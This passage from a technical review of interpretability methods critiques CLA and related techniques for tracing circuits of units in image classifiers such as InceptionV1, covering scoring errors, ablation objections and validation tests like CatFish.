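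The initial guess is A1, which leads to B1 and then C1. The backward sweep selects B2, the unit with the highest score to C1, and then A2, the best source for B2. The forward sweep goes from A2 to B3 and then C2. After one round, the circuit has changed from A1–B1–C1 to A2–B3–C2. In the next round, the backward sweep goes from C2 to B4 and then A1, and the forward sweep returns to B1 and C1. This restores the original circuit, so the two versions alternate forever.

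Counting both neighbours would prevent such cycles, because the total could then never fall. In this example the search would stop at A1–B1–C1, which is also the best circuit. Counting both would not have helped in the earlier example, where A1–B2–C2 is a local optimum under either rule. Cycles may be rare with real scores, and they did not keep Rajaram and colleagues from obtaining finished circuits, but implementations of the pseudocode should still cap the number of rounds.

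### Thresholds and saturation

Even a perfect search can return the wrong circuit if its scores are inaccurate, and activation times gradient has several known weaknesses as a score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe two that come from relying on the slope at a single point.

One problem is that the score jumps suddenly at a threshold. Suppose that *n* = max(0, *m* − 10). When *m* is 9.9, *n* is inactive, so the gradient and the score are both 0. When *m* is 10.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.1. But *n* has an activation of only 0.1, so ablating *m* can lower it by at most 0.1, and the score is about a hundred times too high. In CLA, a barely active unit with a high threshold could therefore take the place of a unit that responds strongly to the concept. Averaging over many images smooths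 out the jump but does not remove the overestimate.

The other weakness is saturation, as in the earlier network where car = min(1, wheel + window). On a photograph with both parts, the wheel and window units both score 0. A single unit of the usual kind cannot saturate, since its response keeps growing with its input, but two in a row can. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the first unit computes max(0, 1 − wheel − window) and the second subtracts the result from 1. Many links between successive layers of InceptionV1 pass through two convolutions, so saturation could occur within a single CLA score.

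Ablating one unit at a time instead of using the gradient would fix the threshold problem but not saturation. A method can fix both by considering the whole path from a reference state, such as zero activation, to the actual one. Integrated gradients does this by averaging the gradient at many points along the path. In the saturated network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the wheel and window units each get 0.5. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, gives the same scores in a single backward pass by comparing each unit's activation with its reference value. Both methods also give the correct score of 0.1 in the threshold example.

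### Units that are always active

As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, activation times gradient implicitly uses a reference state in which everything is zero. This is reasonable for a wheel unit, because zero means no wheel. But some units may be active in almost any photograph. A unit with an activation of 5 on every image and a gradient of 1 scores 5, while a wheel unit with the same gradient and an activation of 2 scores only 2. The car unit does depend on the first unit, but that unit is not specific to cars.

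CLA cannot detect this because it uses only the example images. Attribution patching, a related method common in work on language models, uses two inputs. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on the two inputs, so a component with the same activation on both scores 0. However, someone has to choose the second input. CLA needs only one set of images that share a concept, but it risks including general-purpose units. The size of this risk also depends on the images.

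### Inhibitory links

A unit that suppresses another has a negative gradient and therefore a negative score. Because CLA keeps the highest scores, it ranks a strongly inhibitory unit below one with no effect. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 and a gradient of −2 scores −6, while a unit with no effect scores 0.

This excludes some of the most informative structure that researchers found by hand, such as the inhibition in the curve and dog-head circuits. CLA would probably miss inhibitory links even if it ignored the sign of its scores. The units that inhibit left-facing head detectors respond to right-facing heads, so they will mostly be inactive on images of left-facing dogs, and an inactive unit scores 0 regardless of its gradient.

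Averaging can also hide a link, because positive and negative scores cancel. If *m* raises *n* on half of the images and lowers it equally on the other half, the average is 0. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this when scoring components of language models by dropping the sign on each pair of inputs before averaging. Hamblin and colleagues drop the sign for each image, and were able to split a circle detector into excitatory and inhibitory parts. Kwon and colleagues, whose method builds on the same kind of links as CLA, set negative scores to zero, so their circuits also lack inhibition.

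### Links that skip a layer

Scoring connections only between successive layers works when all information passes through every layer in turn. But many newer networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to its output.

The links CLA can detect then depend on where the researcher measures activations. If the measurement comes after the addition, it includes what the residual connection carried, and the connection appears as a link between a channel and the same channel one layer later. Rajaram and colleagues draw such links in black in their diagram of a circuit in CLIP. The problem is more serious if the researcher measures units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks. A unit in the second block adds to the residual stream, and the fourth block can read the result directly, without involving any unit in the third. CLA would miss this link because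 it never compares the second block with the fourth.

### How large the errors are in practice

Most measurements of the error in gradient scores come from language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects of patching individual edges with the real effects. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (*R*² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large.

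Kramár and colleagues found two main reasons why gradient scores wrongly rank some components as unimportant. First, a component may feed into a flat region of a function, as in the saturated car network. Second, a component may affect the output by two routes with opposite effects. If the effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look close to zero when it is not.

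Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to the part of the network between the component and the output. The curvature of the response at the component itself had almost no correlation with the curvature at the output (*r* = 0.04). In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its real effect on the name-completion task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

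These figures probably overstate the errors in CLA, because its scores cross only one layer, with much less network in between and fewer routes that could cancel. Kwon and colleagues made the only direct comparison in a vision network, and it also favours CLA. Their own method scores links by setting each unit to zero and measuring the change in the next layer. When they removed or restored links in order of score in the last block of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, CLA's order changed the network's performance slightly faster than theirs did. Hamblin and colleagues also raise the concern that scores from the intact network may not show which parts matter once most of the network is gone. Removing parts gradually and updating the scores after each step addresses this, but in their tests it did no better than activation times gradient.

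Zhang and Wang also propose a correction. They add a term for the bend in the curve, which for a single activation gives

*f*(0) ≈ *f*(*a*) − *a* × *f*′(*a*) + ½ *a*² × *f*″(*a*)

Here *f*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, applying the correction in five steps along the path reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18% to 3% of the range of real effects. In Pythia-410M, a single large step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five small steps lowered it to 18%.

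The extra term would do little for InceptionV1. It suits networks whose units have smooth response curves, but an InceptionV1 unit's response is a straight line on either side of a sharp threshold. In the threshold example above, *f*″ is 0 at 10.1, so the corrected score is still 10.1. Taking the gradient at several points helps, and five steps lower the estimate to about 2.

CLA could also measure effects directly, by ablating each unit in the earlier layer. Gradients save a lot of computation when there is one output, because a single backward pass covers every component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a language model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion separate unit activations on a long prompt, far too many to patch one by one. But CLA has one output for each unit in the later layer. Scoring two layers of 500 units against each other takes 500 short backward passes per image,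 one for each later unit. Ablation takes 500 short forward passes, one for each earlier unit, and each pass shows the effect on the entire later layer. The two methods need similar amounts of computation, so the case for gradients is much weaker here than in language models.

Where gradients are the only practical way to score every component, Kramár and colleagues recommend using them to make a shortlist, then patching the shortlisted components from highest score to lowest. This is easy for a CLA circuit of 15 units. Patching the shortlist can identify units that do not belong in the circuit, but not units left out because their scores were too low. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and check whether any group has a large effect.

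### Choosing the circuit width

The method does not specify how large *k* should be. Rajaram and colleagues used five units per layer for the car circuit and a range of values, some much larger, for their experiments on removing circuits. To check how much the choice matters, they traced each circuit from scratch at increasing values of *k* and measured the overlap between consecutive circuits, meaning the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one.

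Two circuits of different widths cannot overlap completely. If all 50 units in a layer of the narrower circuit also appear among the 55 in the wider one, the overlap is 50/55, or about 0.91, which Rajaram and colleagues use as the baseline. They report that the overlap of consecutive circuits never fell below 0.85. At these widths, an overlap of 0.85 means that about 48 of the 50 units remain, so widening a circuit mostly adds units and seldom replaces them.

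This result does not cover circuits as narrow as the car circuit. Circuits with five and six units per layer can overlap by at most 5/6, or 0.83, which is below the reported minimum. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of *k* matters more at very low values. One would also expect local optima to cause trouble there, because a single wrong unit makes up a large part of each layer's total.

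Stability is also limited evidence, because every value of *k* uses the same table of scores. The check tests how the circuit is assembled, not whether the scores are correct. A unit whose score is a hundred times too high would appear in every circuit, and the overlap would still be high. Wide circuits should be stable almost automatically, since adding a few units to 50 hardly changes the totals that decide which units stay.

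Rajaram and colleagues consider the fixed shape of the circuit to be CLA's main limitation. The researcher can set a different width for each layer but must do so in advance, and CLA always keeps that many units. Suppose a network uses two units for a concept in one layer and 30 in the next. With *k* = 5, CLA adds three irrelevant units to the first layer and leaves out 25 relevant ones from the second. The irrelevant units then count towards the totals used to choose which units to keep in the second layer. CLA also treats every unit in one layer as connected to every unit in the next. A circuit with five units in each of three layers therefore always has 50 edges, and only their scores distinguish strong links from negligible ones.

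Kwon and colleagues replaced the fixed width with a statistical threshold that keeps only unusually strong links, so the number of units can vary from layer to layer, though the user still has to choose how strict the threshold is. The researchers tried five settings on ResNet-50, from the 60th to the 95th percentile of the scores, and measured how far the network's logits fell when they removed the resulting circuits. At the strictest setting, the average logit fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Looser settings kept more units but did not consistently produce a larger fall, so the researchers suspected that most of the additional units were redundant.

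## Checking traced circuits against a hand-found circuit and a known concept hierarchy

A search can converge on the wrong 15 units, so Rajaram and colleagues tested CLA on two problems where they already knew part of the answer. The first was the car circuit that researchers had found by hand in InceptionV1. For the second, they trained a network on pictures that each contain two objects, so they knew which concepts made up each class.

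### Recovering the car circuit

For the car test, they ran CLA with *k* = 5 on the 100 car photographs, searching mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. These are the fourth to sixth of the nine main layers that *Summit* (2019) lists for InceptionV1. The hand-found circuit has four units in these layers: 491, 237 and 373 in mixed4b, which detect parts of cars, and 447 in mixed4c, which is the car detector. CLA returned all four, along with 11 others that respond selectively to cars.

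A random choice would almost never do this. Mixed4b and mixed4c have 512 units each. Five units picked at random from mixed4b include the three known ones with probability

(5 × 4 × 3) / (512 × 511 × 510) ≈ 1 in 2.2 million

Five units picked at random from the 512 in mixed4c would include unit 447 with probability 5/512, or about 1 in 102. The chance of both is about 1 in 228 million.

But any method that favours units active on cars would do far better than a random choice. Suppose 20 units in each layer respond to cars, and a method picks five of those 20 at random. It would find all four known units about once in 456 attempts, or once in 24 if only 10 units per layer respond to cars. The four matches are also not independent. The three units in mixed4b belong to the hand-found circuit because they have the largest weights into unit 447. CLA's scores use gradients, and the gradient between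 two active units depends on the weights that link them. So once CLA had selected unit 447, it was more likely to select those three units too.

The test measures recall, which is the share of the known units that a method finds. CLA's recall was 4 out of 4, but a "circuit" containing every unit in each layer would score the same. The test can't measure precision, the share of the returned units that belong in the circuit, because nobody has a complete list of the units that do. If only the four known units counted as correct, precision would be 4 out of 15, or 27%. That figure could be too low, because the hand-drawn diagram shows only three of the connections into unit 447 and doesn't cover mixed4d, which contains five of CLA's units. The 11 extra units could be errors or parts of the circuit that people missed.

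*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) reports a test of ACDC, an automatic method for language models, on GPT-2 small. ACDC selected 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Its precision was therefore perfect, but precision doesn't measure how many of the hand-found edges ACDC missed.

The evidence for CLA's extra units is that they respond most strongly to photographs of cars, which doesn't establish that the network depends on them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored the selectivity of each unit in several image classifiers, from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They set units to zero and measured the harm to the network's performance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10,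 a set of small photographs, zeroing more selective units tended to do less harm (rank correlation −0.43). In ResNet-50, zeroing highly selective units did no more harm than zeroing others.

Olah and colleagues found that mixed4d spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, while CLA's five units in that layer detect cars. Both can be true, because a layer can contain some units that mainly detect cars and others that carry a weaker car signal. But if the dog units carry much of the signal, CLA's circuit leaves out an important part of the mechanism. Comparing CLA's output with the four known units doesn't test this, since none of them is in mixed4d.

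### Patching in activations from a banana

To test whether the network uses the car circuit, Rajaram and colleagues disrupted the circuit while the network processed photographs of sports cars. They used path patching, which replaces only the signal that travels along chosen connections. A circuit with five units in each of three layers has 125 paths from its first layer to its last. The researchers replaced the signal from the car photograph along all 125 paths with the signal from a randomly chosen photograph of a banana.

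They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after the patch. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. For example, if the network gave 90% to "sports car" and 10% to "minivan", and the patch changed these to 50% each, the divergence would be about 0.37. Patching CLA's circuit changed the output more than patching units chosen at random, by the size of their weights, or by how strongly they affected the scores of the car classes.

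This supports the claim that the circuit affects the network's predictions, but the evidence has two limitations. First, the divergence measures how much the output changed, not whether the network stopped detecting a car. Bananas differ from cars in almost every way, so the patch also replaces signals about roads, metal and straight edges, and general-purpose units in the circuit would add to the effect. A similar measurement on photographs without cars would help to separate car-specific effects from general ones, but the test used only sports cars. Second, path patching favours sets of strongly linked units, which CLA is designed to find. A rival method might select units that each matter a lot but are only weakly linked, and patching the paths between them would have little effect.

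### Two ways to remove a circuit

For their other experiments, Rajaram and colleagues devised two procedures that set units to zero. They call the milder one edge pruning:

1. Run the network normally and store the activations in the circuit's first two layers.
2. Run it again, and set the circuit's units in the first layer to zero.
3. Compute the second layer from these altered activations.
4. Give every second-layer unit outside the circuit its stored value back.
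5. Run the rest of the network from there.

The missing signals affect only the circuit's own second-layer units, so the procedure cuts the edges between the two parts of the circuit and leaves all others intact.

Circuit pruning also starts by storing the normal activations, but it covers every layer of the circuit. On the second run, in each of these layers, it sets the circuit's units to zero and all other units to their stored values.

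Suppose a first layer contains wheel, window and body units, each with activation 1. In the second layer, a car unit adds all three and a truck unit adds wheel and body. The circuit includes the wheel, window and car units but mistakenly leaves out the body unit.

| Unit | In the circuit | Normal | Edge pruning | Circuit pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
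| Body | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the restoring step, the truck unit would fall to 1, because it also uses the wheel unit. Edge pruning leaves the car unit at 1, which shows that the circuit is missing one of the car unit's inputs. Circuit pruning sets the car unit to 0 directly, so the test doesn't detect the missing input.

The example also shows a weakness of circuit pruning. Every second-layer value is now either zero or a stored value, so the first layer has no effect on the result, and zeroing the car unit alone would give exactly the same result. If Rajaram and colleagues ran the procedure as their pseudocode describes it, only the zeros in the last layer of a circuit of any length can affect the output of a network like InceptionV1, where all information passes through each layer in turn. They introduce circuit pruning as a way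 to measure the effect of the entire circuit, but it would then measure only the effect of the last layer. Edge pruning never uses the circuit's third layer, so a three-layer circuit could have entirely the wrong units there and still pass.

They used edge pruning for the experiments with composite images and circuit pruning to protect CLIP from misleading text.

### CatFish, a dataset with known concepts

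You can't tell from ImageNet's labels which simpler concepts a network uses to recognise a class. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built CatFish, a dataset whose 20 classes are pairs of objects drawn from 10 ImageNet classes, such as "tabby-pajama" and "sportscar-loafer". To make a picture, they shrank one photograph of each object in the pair to 100 by 100 pixels and placed both, without overlap, on a 300-by-300 background of ImageNet's average colour. They made 3,000 training pictures per pair, then fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained InceptionV1 until it could name the pairs.

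To trace a concept such as "tabby", they gave CLA 25 pictures, each showing small photographs of two different tabby cats on a plain background. The plain background largely avoids the problem of examples that share a setting, such as car photographs that all show roads, although the small photographs still have backgrounds of their own. They ran CLA on the network's last three layers, cut the edges of the resulting circuit and measured accuracy on two groups of classes. For "tabby", the positive group is the four classes that contain a tabby cat and the negative group is the other 16. If the circuit is right, cutting it should lower accuracy on the positive group but not on the negative group.

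They varied the circuit width and compared CLA with three other ways of choosing the same number of units per layer:

| How they chose the units | Accuracy on classes with the concept | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLA | Large fall | Small rise |
| Most active on the example pictures | Smaller but clear fall | Small rise |
| Largest weights | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Random | Almost no change | Almost no change |

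The small rise occurs because the intact network sometimes misclassifies other pictures as one of the tabby classes, and it does so less often once it can no longer detect tabbies.

The comparison with the most active units is the most informative, because those units also depend on the example pictures. CLA mostly chose different units, so many units must respond strongly to tabby cats but have little effect on the output. This agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found about selectivity. CLA can skip such units because its score includes a gradient.

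The negative classes are a weaker test than they appear. A unit that responds only to tabby cats is already near zero on pictures of sports cars or hotpots, so setting it to zero changes very little. Any set of tabby-specific units would pass, whether or not the network uses them. The test does rule out a circuit full of general-purpose units, because setting those to zero would have harmed performance on all the classes.

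This is still more than many circuits achieve. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing them usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size. But with one of the two tracing methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of single units were much more specific. A method can therefore outperform a random control and still find little that is specific to a task, so the selective damage in CatFish is important evidence for CLA.

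The comparison with the largest weights is much less fair. Ranking units by the size of their weights skips most of what Olah and colleagues did by hand, such as starting from a known car detector and checking what each connected unit detects. Rajaram and colleagues do not specify a starting unit for this baseline. If it had none, it would have chosen the same units for tabby cats as for sports cars, which would explain why it did no better than a random choice. In the car circuit, which had a starting unit, CLA also found the units connected by the three largest weights. The CatFish result therefore shows that weight size alone is a poor guide, but not that CLA outperforms a person who studies the weights. In a fairer test, a researcher would start from one tabby unit, trace its inputs by hand and prune the result.

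### A sports car next to a loafer

Rajaram and colleagues also checked what the network predicted after they pruned the sports car circuit. For pictures of a sports car and a loafer, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the classes that contain a loafer. Their poster lists five such classes, which pair the loafer with a sports car, a pajama, a shopping cart, a hotpot and a petri dish.

A simple model shows why the probability should spread evenly. Suppose the network computes each class's logit by adding the evidence for its two objects, and a clear picture of an object gives evidence of 5. The network turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

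| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sportscar-loafer | 10 | 95% | 5 | 20% |
| Each of the 4 other loafer classes | 5 | 0.6% | 5 | 20% |
| Each of the 3 other sports car classes | 5 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Each of the 12 remaining classes | 0 | Under 0.01% | 0 | 0.1% |

Without the evidence for a sports car, the network still recognises the loafer but no longer identifies the object next to it, so each of the five loafer classes gets about 20%.

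This is the best evidence that the circuit represents a concept. Unlike the negative classes, these pictures contain a sports car, so pruning changes the activations a lot. If pruning had damaged the network in general, the probability would probably have spread over all 20 classes or moved to a class without a loafer. The result also suggests that the network doesn't recognise "sportscar-loafer" as a single pattern. If it did, there would be no reason for its predictions to be divided among the other loafer classes once that pattern was lost.

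When the researchers pruned tabby circuits of increasing width, the probability of the correct class fell gradually. This suggests that many units contribute to the concept and that no particular width marks the circuit's true boundary.

### Do class circuits consist of concept circuits?

If the network recognises "tabby-pajama" by combining a tabby circuit with a pajama circuit, the circuit for the class should contain the units of both. To test this, Rajaram and colleagues ran CLA on 25 pictures from the class with 2*k* units per layer, and separately on each concept with *k* units per layer. The class circuit overlapped heavily with the union of the two concept circuits. Circuits for different classes also shared units. Those for "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" had five in common across three layers, and tabby cats activated all five strongly.

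The overlap expected by chance grows with *k*. Two random sets of 2*k* units from a layer of *N* units have an expected overlap of about *k*/(*N* − *k*). In a layer of 800 units, that is 0.05 for *k* = 40 but 0.33 for *k* = 200, so a high overlap is stronger evidence of a match for narrow circuits than for wide ones.

The researchers conclude that the concept circuits combine directly to form the class circuits, but the overlap between them may partly result from how the researchers made the pictures. A picture in the "tabby-pajama" class shows a tabby cat and a pajama in separate places on a plain background. A convolutional unit responds to a limited region, so many units will respond to the cat much as they would in a picture of two cats. CLA's scores on the class pictures should then be roughly a mixture of its scores for the two concepts, and largely the same units would score highest.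 This would happen even if the network combined the two objects in some other way in its final steps. The pruning experiments support the researchers' conclusion better, because removing a concept's circuit impaired the network on the classes that contain that concept.

A more general limitation is that the researchers know the hierarchy of the data but not the one the network uses. Every "tabby-pajama" picture contains a tabby cat, but the network could recognise the class in another way. For example, CatFish uses only 20 of the 45 possible pairs, and petri dishes appear only with tabby cats and loafers. A network that detects a petri dish therefore only has to tell those two apart, and it might need only fur to do so. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet also makes the task easier for CLA, because that network had already learned to recognise all ten objects as separate classes.

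A stricter test would use a network whose mechanism the researchers had built themselves. Researchers have done this for language models by compiling transformers with known circuits, as Liu and Chen (2026) note in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. With such a network, researchers could measure both recall and precision.

### Objections to setting units to zero

Both pruning procedures treat zero as meaning that a feature is absent. But if a unit rarely or never takes that value, later layers receive a combination of signals that doesn't occur in normal use, and their response may reveal little about how the network usually works. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says that zero ablation typically takes a network outside its normal range unless layers were randomly dropped during training. It recommends resampling, a form of activation patching, because a value taken from another input has at least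 occurred naturally. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that resampling or averaging removes only the information that varies between inputs, while zeroing also removes whatever is constant across them.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may carry false information or conflict with other components. For example, zeroing a tabby unit deletes evidence of a tabby, but may also indicate that there is definitely no tabby while other units are still active for whiskers and striped fur.

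To isolate the effect of deletion, they search for the constant that does the least harm. Any constant deletes all the information a component carries about the input, so if zero does more harm than the best constant, the difference must come from spoofing. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did only 11% as much harm as zero for the median component, so most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. The best constant also did only 33% as much harm as averages.

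Natural values do not fully solve the problem, because values that are each normal can form an abnormal combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that two units' activations always fall within a circle of radius 1. Relative to the circle's centre, one input puts them at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Both pruning procedures create mixtures like this when they combine zeros with stored values. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it makes no difference to later computation and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

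Liu and Chen tested how easily this could mislead researchers by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions produced the expected answer by activating them. On one task, measuring how far the altered activations were from their nearest normal neighbours was worse than guessing at identifying these cases. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention in Qwen2.5-7B, so the danger depends on the model and the method.

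These objections are weaker for a convolutional network like InceptionV1 than for a language model. InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero, so a unit that detects tabby cats will often be at zero when the picture has no tabby cat. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in image classifiers to their average did more harm than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that the average of a usually inactive unit is a faint signal that its feature is present, so setting the unit to its average sends that signal on every picture. The argument for zero is weaker for units that are always active and for wide circuits, where pruning zeroes many units at once.

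CLA's results also give some evidence against gross disruption, since the network still recognised the loafer after pruning and the banana test used natural values instead of zeros. But neither shows how much of the fall in accuracy came from spoofing. Repeating the CatFish experiments with resampled or optimal values would help measure that. Li and Subramani did a similar check on their language-model circuits by switching from zero to average values, and their conclusions held.

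### The missing test of sufficiency

Pruning tests only whether a circuit is necessary, whatever the replacement value. Rajaram and colleagues did not test whether their circuits are also sufficient. A circuit can be necessary but incomplete, like the wheel unit alone in the small network from the first section. Different circuits for the same task can also pass a necessity test. Li and Subramani used two tracing methods, and both found single-unit circuits whose removal considerably hurt performance on most tasks, but the average overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task was only 0.16.

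Żukowska and colleagues test whether circuits in vision transformers are sufficient by using pairs of images. Each pair consists of a photograph, such as one of a zebra, and a copy in which software has replaced the zebra with plausible background. They keep the zebra photograph's signals along the circuit's edges, use the edited photograph's signals everywhere else, and check whether the model still recognises a zebra.

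A tabby circuit cannot predict a CatFish class by itself, so CLA would need a modified version of this test. A researcher could run the network on a picture with the tabby cat removed, insert the activations of the circuit's first-layer units from the original picture, and measure how much the circuit's later units return to their normal activation. If they recovered little, the circuit would be missing important inputs. Leaving out one first-layer unit at a time would then identify any that contribute nothing, giving an estimate of precision, which the car test could not provide.

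## Other ways to trace circuits through a network's own units

CLA looks for well-connected units but does not establish whether they are sufficient. Some other methods aim for sufficiency. Hamblin and colleagues, for example, start from a single unit and remove as many of its upstream connections as they can while keeping its activations the same. Later methods start from an output class or a single image.

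### Pruning back from one unit

The method takes a unit and a set of images. It removes kernels, the small grids of weights that each link a unit to one unit in the layer below, so what remains is a set of edges. Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's activation on image *x* in the full network, and *f̂*(*x*) its activation after pruning. The goal is to keep at most κ kernels while making this total as small as possible:

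Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)|, summed over the images

Each kernel either keeps its trained weights or becomes zero. Hamblin and colleagues rule out retraining because they want a circuit that the original network already contains, whereas engineers who prune a network to make it faster usually retrain it after each cut.

There are far too many subsets of kernels to try them all, so the method gives each kernel a score and keeps the κ highest. The researchers compared three scores from earlier work on pruning:

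- ActGrad applies activation times gradient to the kernel's output at each position, without the signs.
- SNIP multiplies each of the kernel's weights by the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to that weight, then drops the signs and averages over the weights.
- FORCE is a gradual version of SNIP, with ten rounds of scoring and removal.

ActGrad and SNIP score a kernel differently when its effects cancel. Suppose a kernel raises the unit's activation at one position in the image and lowers it equally at another. ActGrad drops the sign at each position, so the kernel gets a high score. SNIP uses the gradient for each weight, which sums the effects over all positions, so the two effects cancel and the score can be close to zero.

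The researchers tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet-18, and on a version of AlexNet that they trained further with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. In each network, they picked 60 units at random from the third convolutional layer onwards, and scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class. They pruned each unit's circuit to 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels that can affect the unit. At each size, they measured the correlation between the unit's original activations and its activations after pruning. The three scores did about equally well, though ActGrad sometimes did slightly better.

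In the AlexNet with the penalty, all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with only half of their kernels. With fewer kernels, the correlation varied widely between units. Some units kept a high correlation even with 0.1% of their kernels, but about 81% of circuits that size had no connected path from the image to the unit, and the researchers gave those a correlation of 0.

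One AlexNet unit in the third convolutional layer depended on 12,864 kernels. A circuit with only 13 of them gave activations highly correlated with the original ones, and it was small enough to draw in full. The thickest edges in the diagram show that the unit responds mainly to a magenta dot right of centre, whereas its feature visualisation alone might have suggested something far more complex. The diagram therefore explains the unit from the pixels up, which the hand-drawn car circuit could not do. This is a favourable case, though, because the unit has few layers before it.

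Correlation is a more lenient measure than the stated goal. If a unit's activations on three images are 2, 4 and 6, a circuit that gives 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect correlation. One that gives −1, −2 and −3 also counts as perfect, because the researchers ignored the sign. A high correlation means someone could work out the original activations from the circuit's, but not that later layers would receive the right values. The researchers also measured correlation on the same 2,000 photographs they used to choose the kernels, so the results may be somewhat worse on new photographs.

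### Separate circuits inside one unit

Pruning can also help determine what a polysemantic unit computes. A unit that responds to both cats and cars might detect some shape they share that people overlook, or it might combine two unrelated computations. If it detects a shared shape, a circuit that preserves its response to cats should also preserve its response to cars.

Hamblin and colleagues tried this on a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network once to preserve the unit's response to terriers and once to preserve its response to cylinders. As they removed more kernels, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit lost its response to terriers well before its response to cylinders. The two circuits shared their first-layer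 kernels, which detect generic features such as edges, but diverged in later layers. As a control, they mixed the images, split them at random into two halves and pruned a circuit for each half. Those two circuits mostly overlapped, and each worked equally well on the other's images. A unit that responds to monkey faces and written text also had a separate circuit for each.

But a unit can split into separate circuits without being polysemantic. The researchers showed quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations to a unit that detects concentric circles. A circuit they pruned for one arc responded to arcs of every size at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. Circuits for two orientations shared less than 10% of their kernels. By this test alone, the circle detector looks as divided as the terrier unit. The split shows that the network computes two responses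 separately, but a person still has to judge whether they belong to one concept.

In this experiment, the researchers sorted the images before tracing the circuits. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) instead use the circuits to sort the images. They take the 100 images that activate a unit most and, for each image, score every unit in the layer below by activation times gradient. They then use k-means clustering to divide the resulting lists of scores into a chosen number of groups, each of which defines a "virtual" unit. To decide which virtual unit a new image activates, they find the group nearest to its list of scores.

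An invented unit shows why this can work. It adds up the contributions of three units in the layer below, where a contribution is an activation times a weight:

| Unit below | Weight | Contribution on a dog | Contribution on a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Parallel lines | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Edge | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 8 |

The unit's activation is 8 on both pictures, so it can't distinguish them, but the two lists of contributions are very different.

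Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets and used CLIP to measure the similarity of the image patches in each group. The groups were more uniform than those from an earlier method that clusters the network's activations. Activations reflect everything in a picture, including objects such as boats or aeroplanes that have nothing to do with the unit. In ResNet-50, grouping made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units, so by this measure most units have one main meaning.

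CLIP's groupings do not always match what a unit responds to, however. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills, but CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups. The number of groups also matters, because a unit with three meanings splits badly into two.

PURE leaves the network unchanged, so a researcher can't ablate or visualise a virtual unit directly. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead rebuild the network so that each meaning has a real unit. Their method would split the invented unit into a dog unit without the parallel-lines connection and a maze unit without the snout connection. On the dog, these have activations of 8 and 2. Both include the edge connection, so their sum of 10 counts it twice. A third unit contains only that connection,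 and the network subtracts its activation of 2 to get back to 8. In ResNet-50, the researchers split a unit that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Across all the units they split, the new unit for the first class had 114% of the original activation on images of that class, while the new unit for the second class had −9%. On images of the second class, the first unit had −21% and the second had 125%. The method needs class labels and handles only two meanings at a time.

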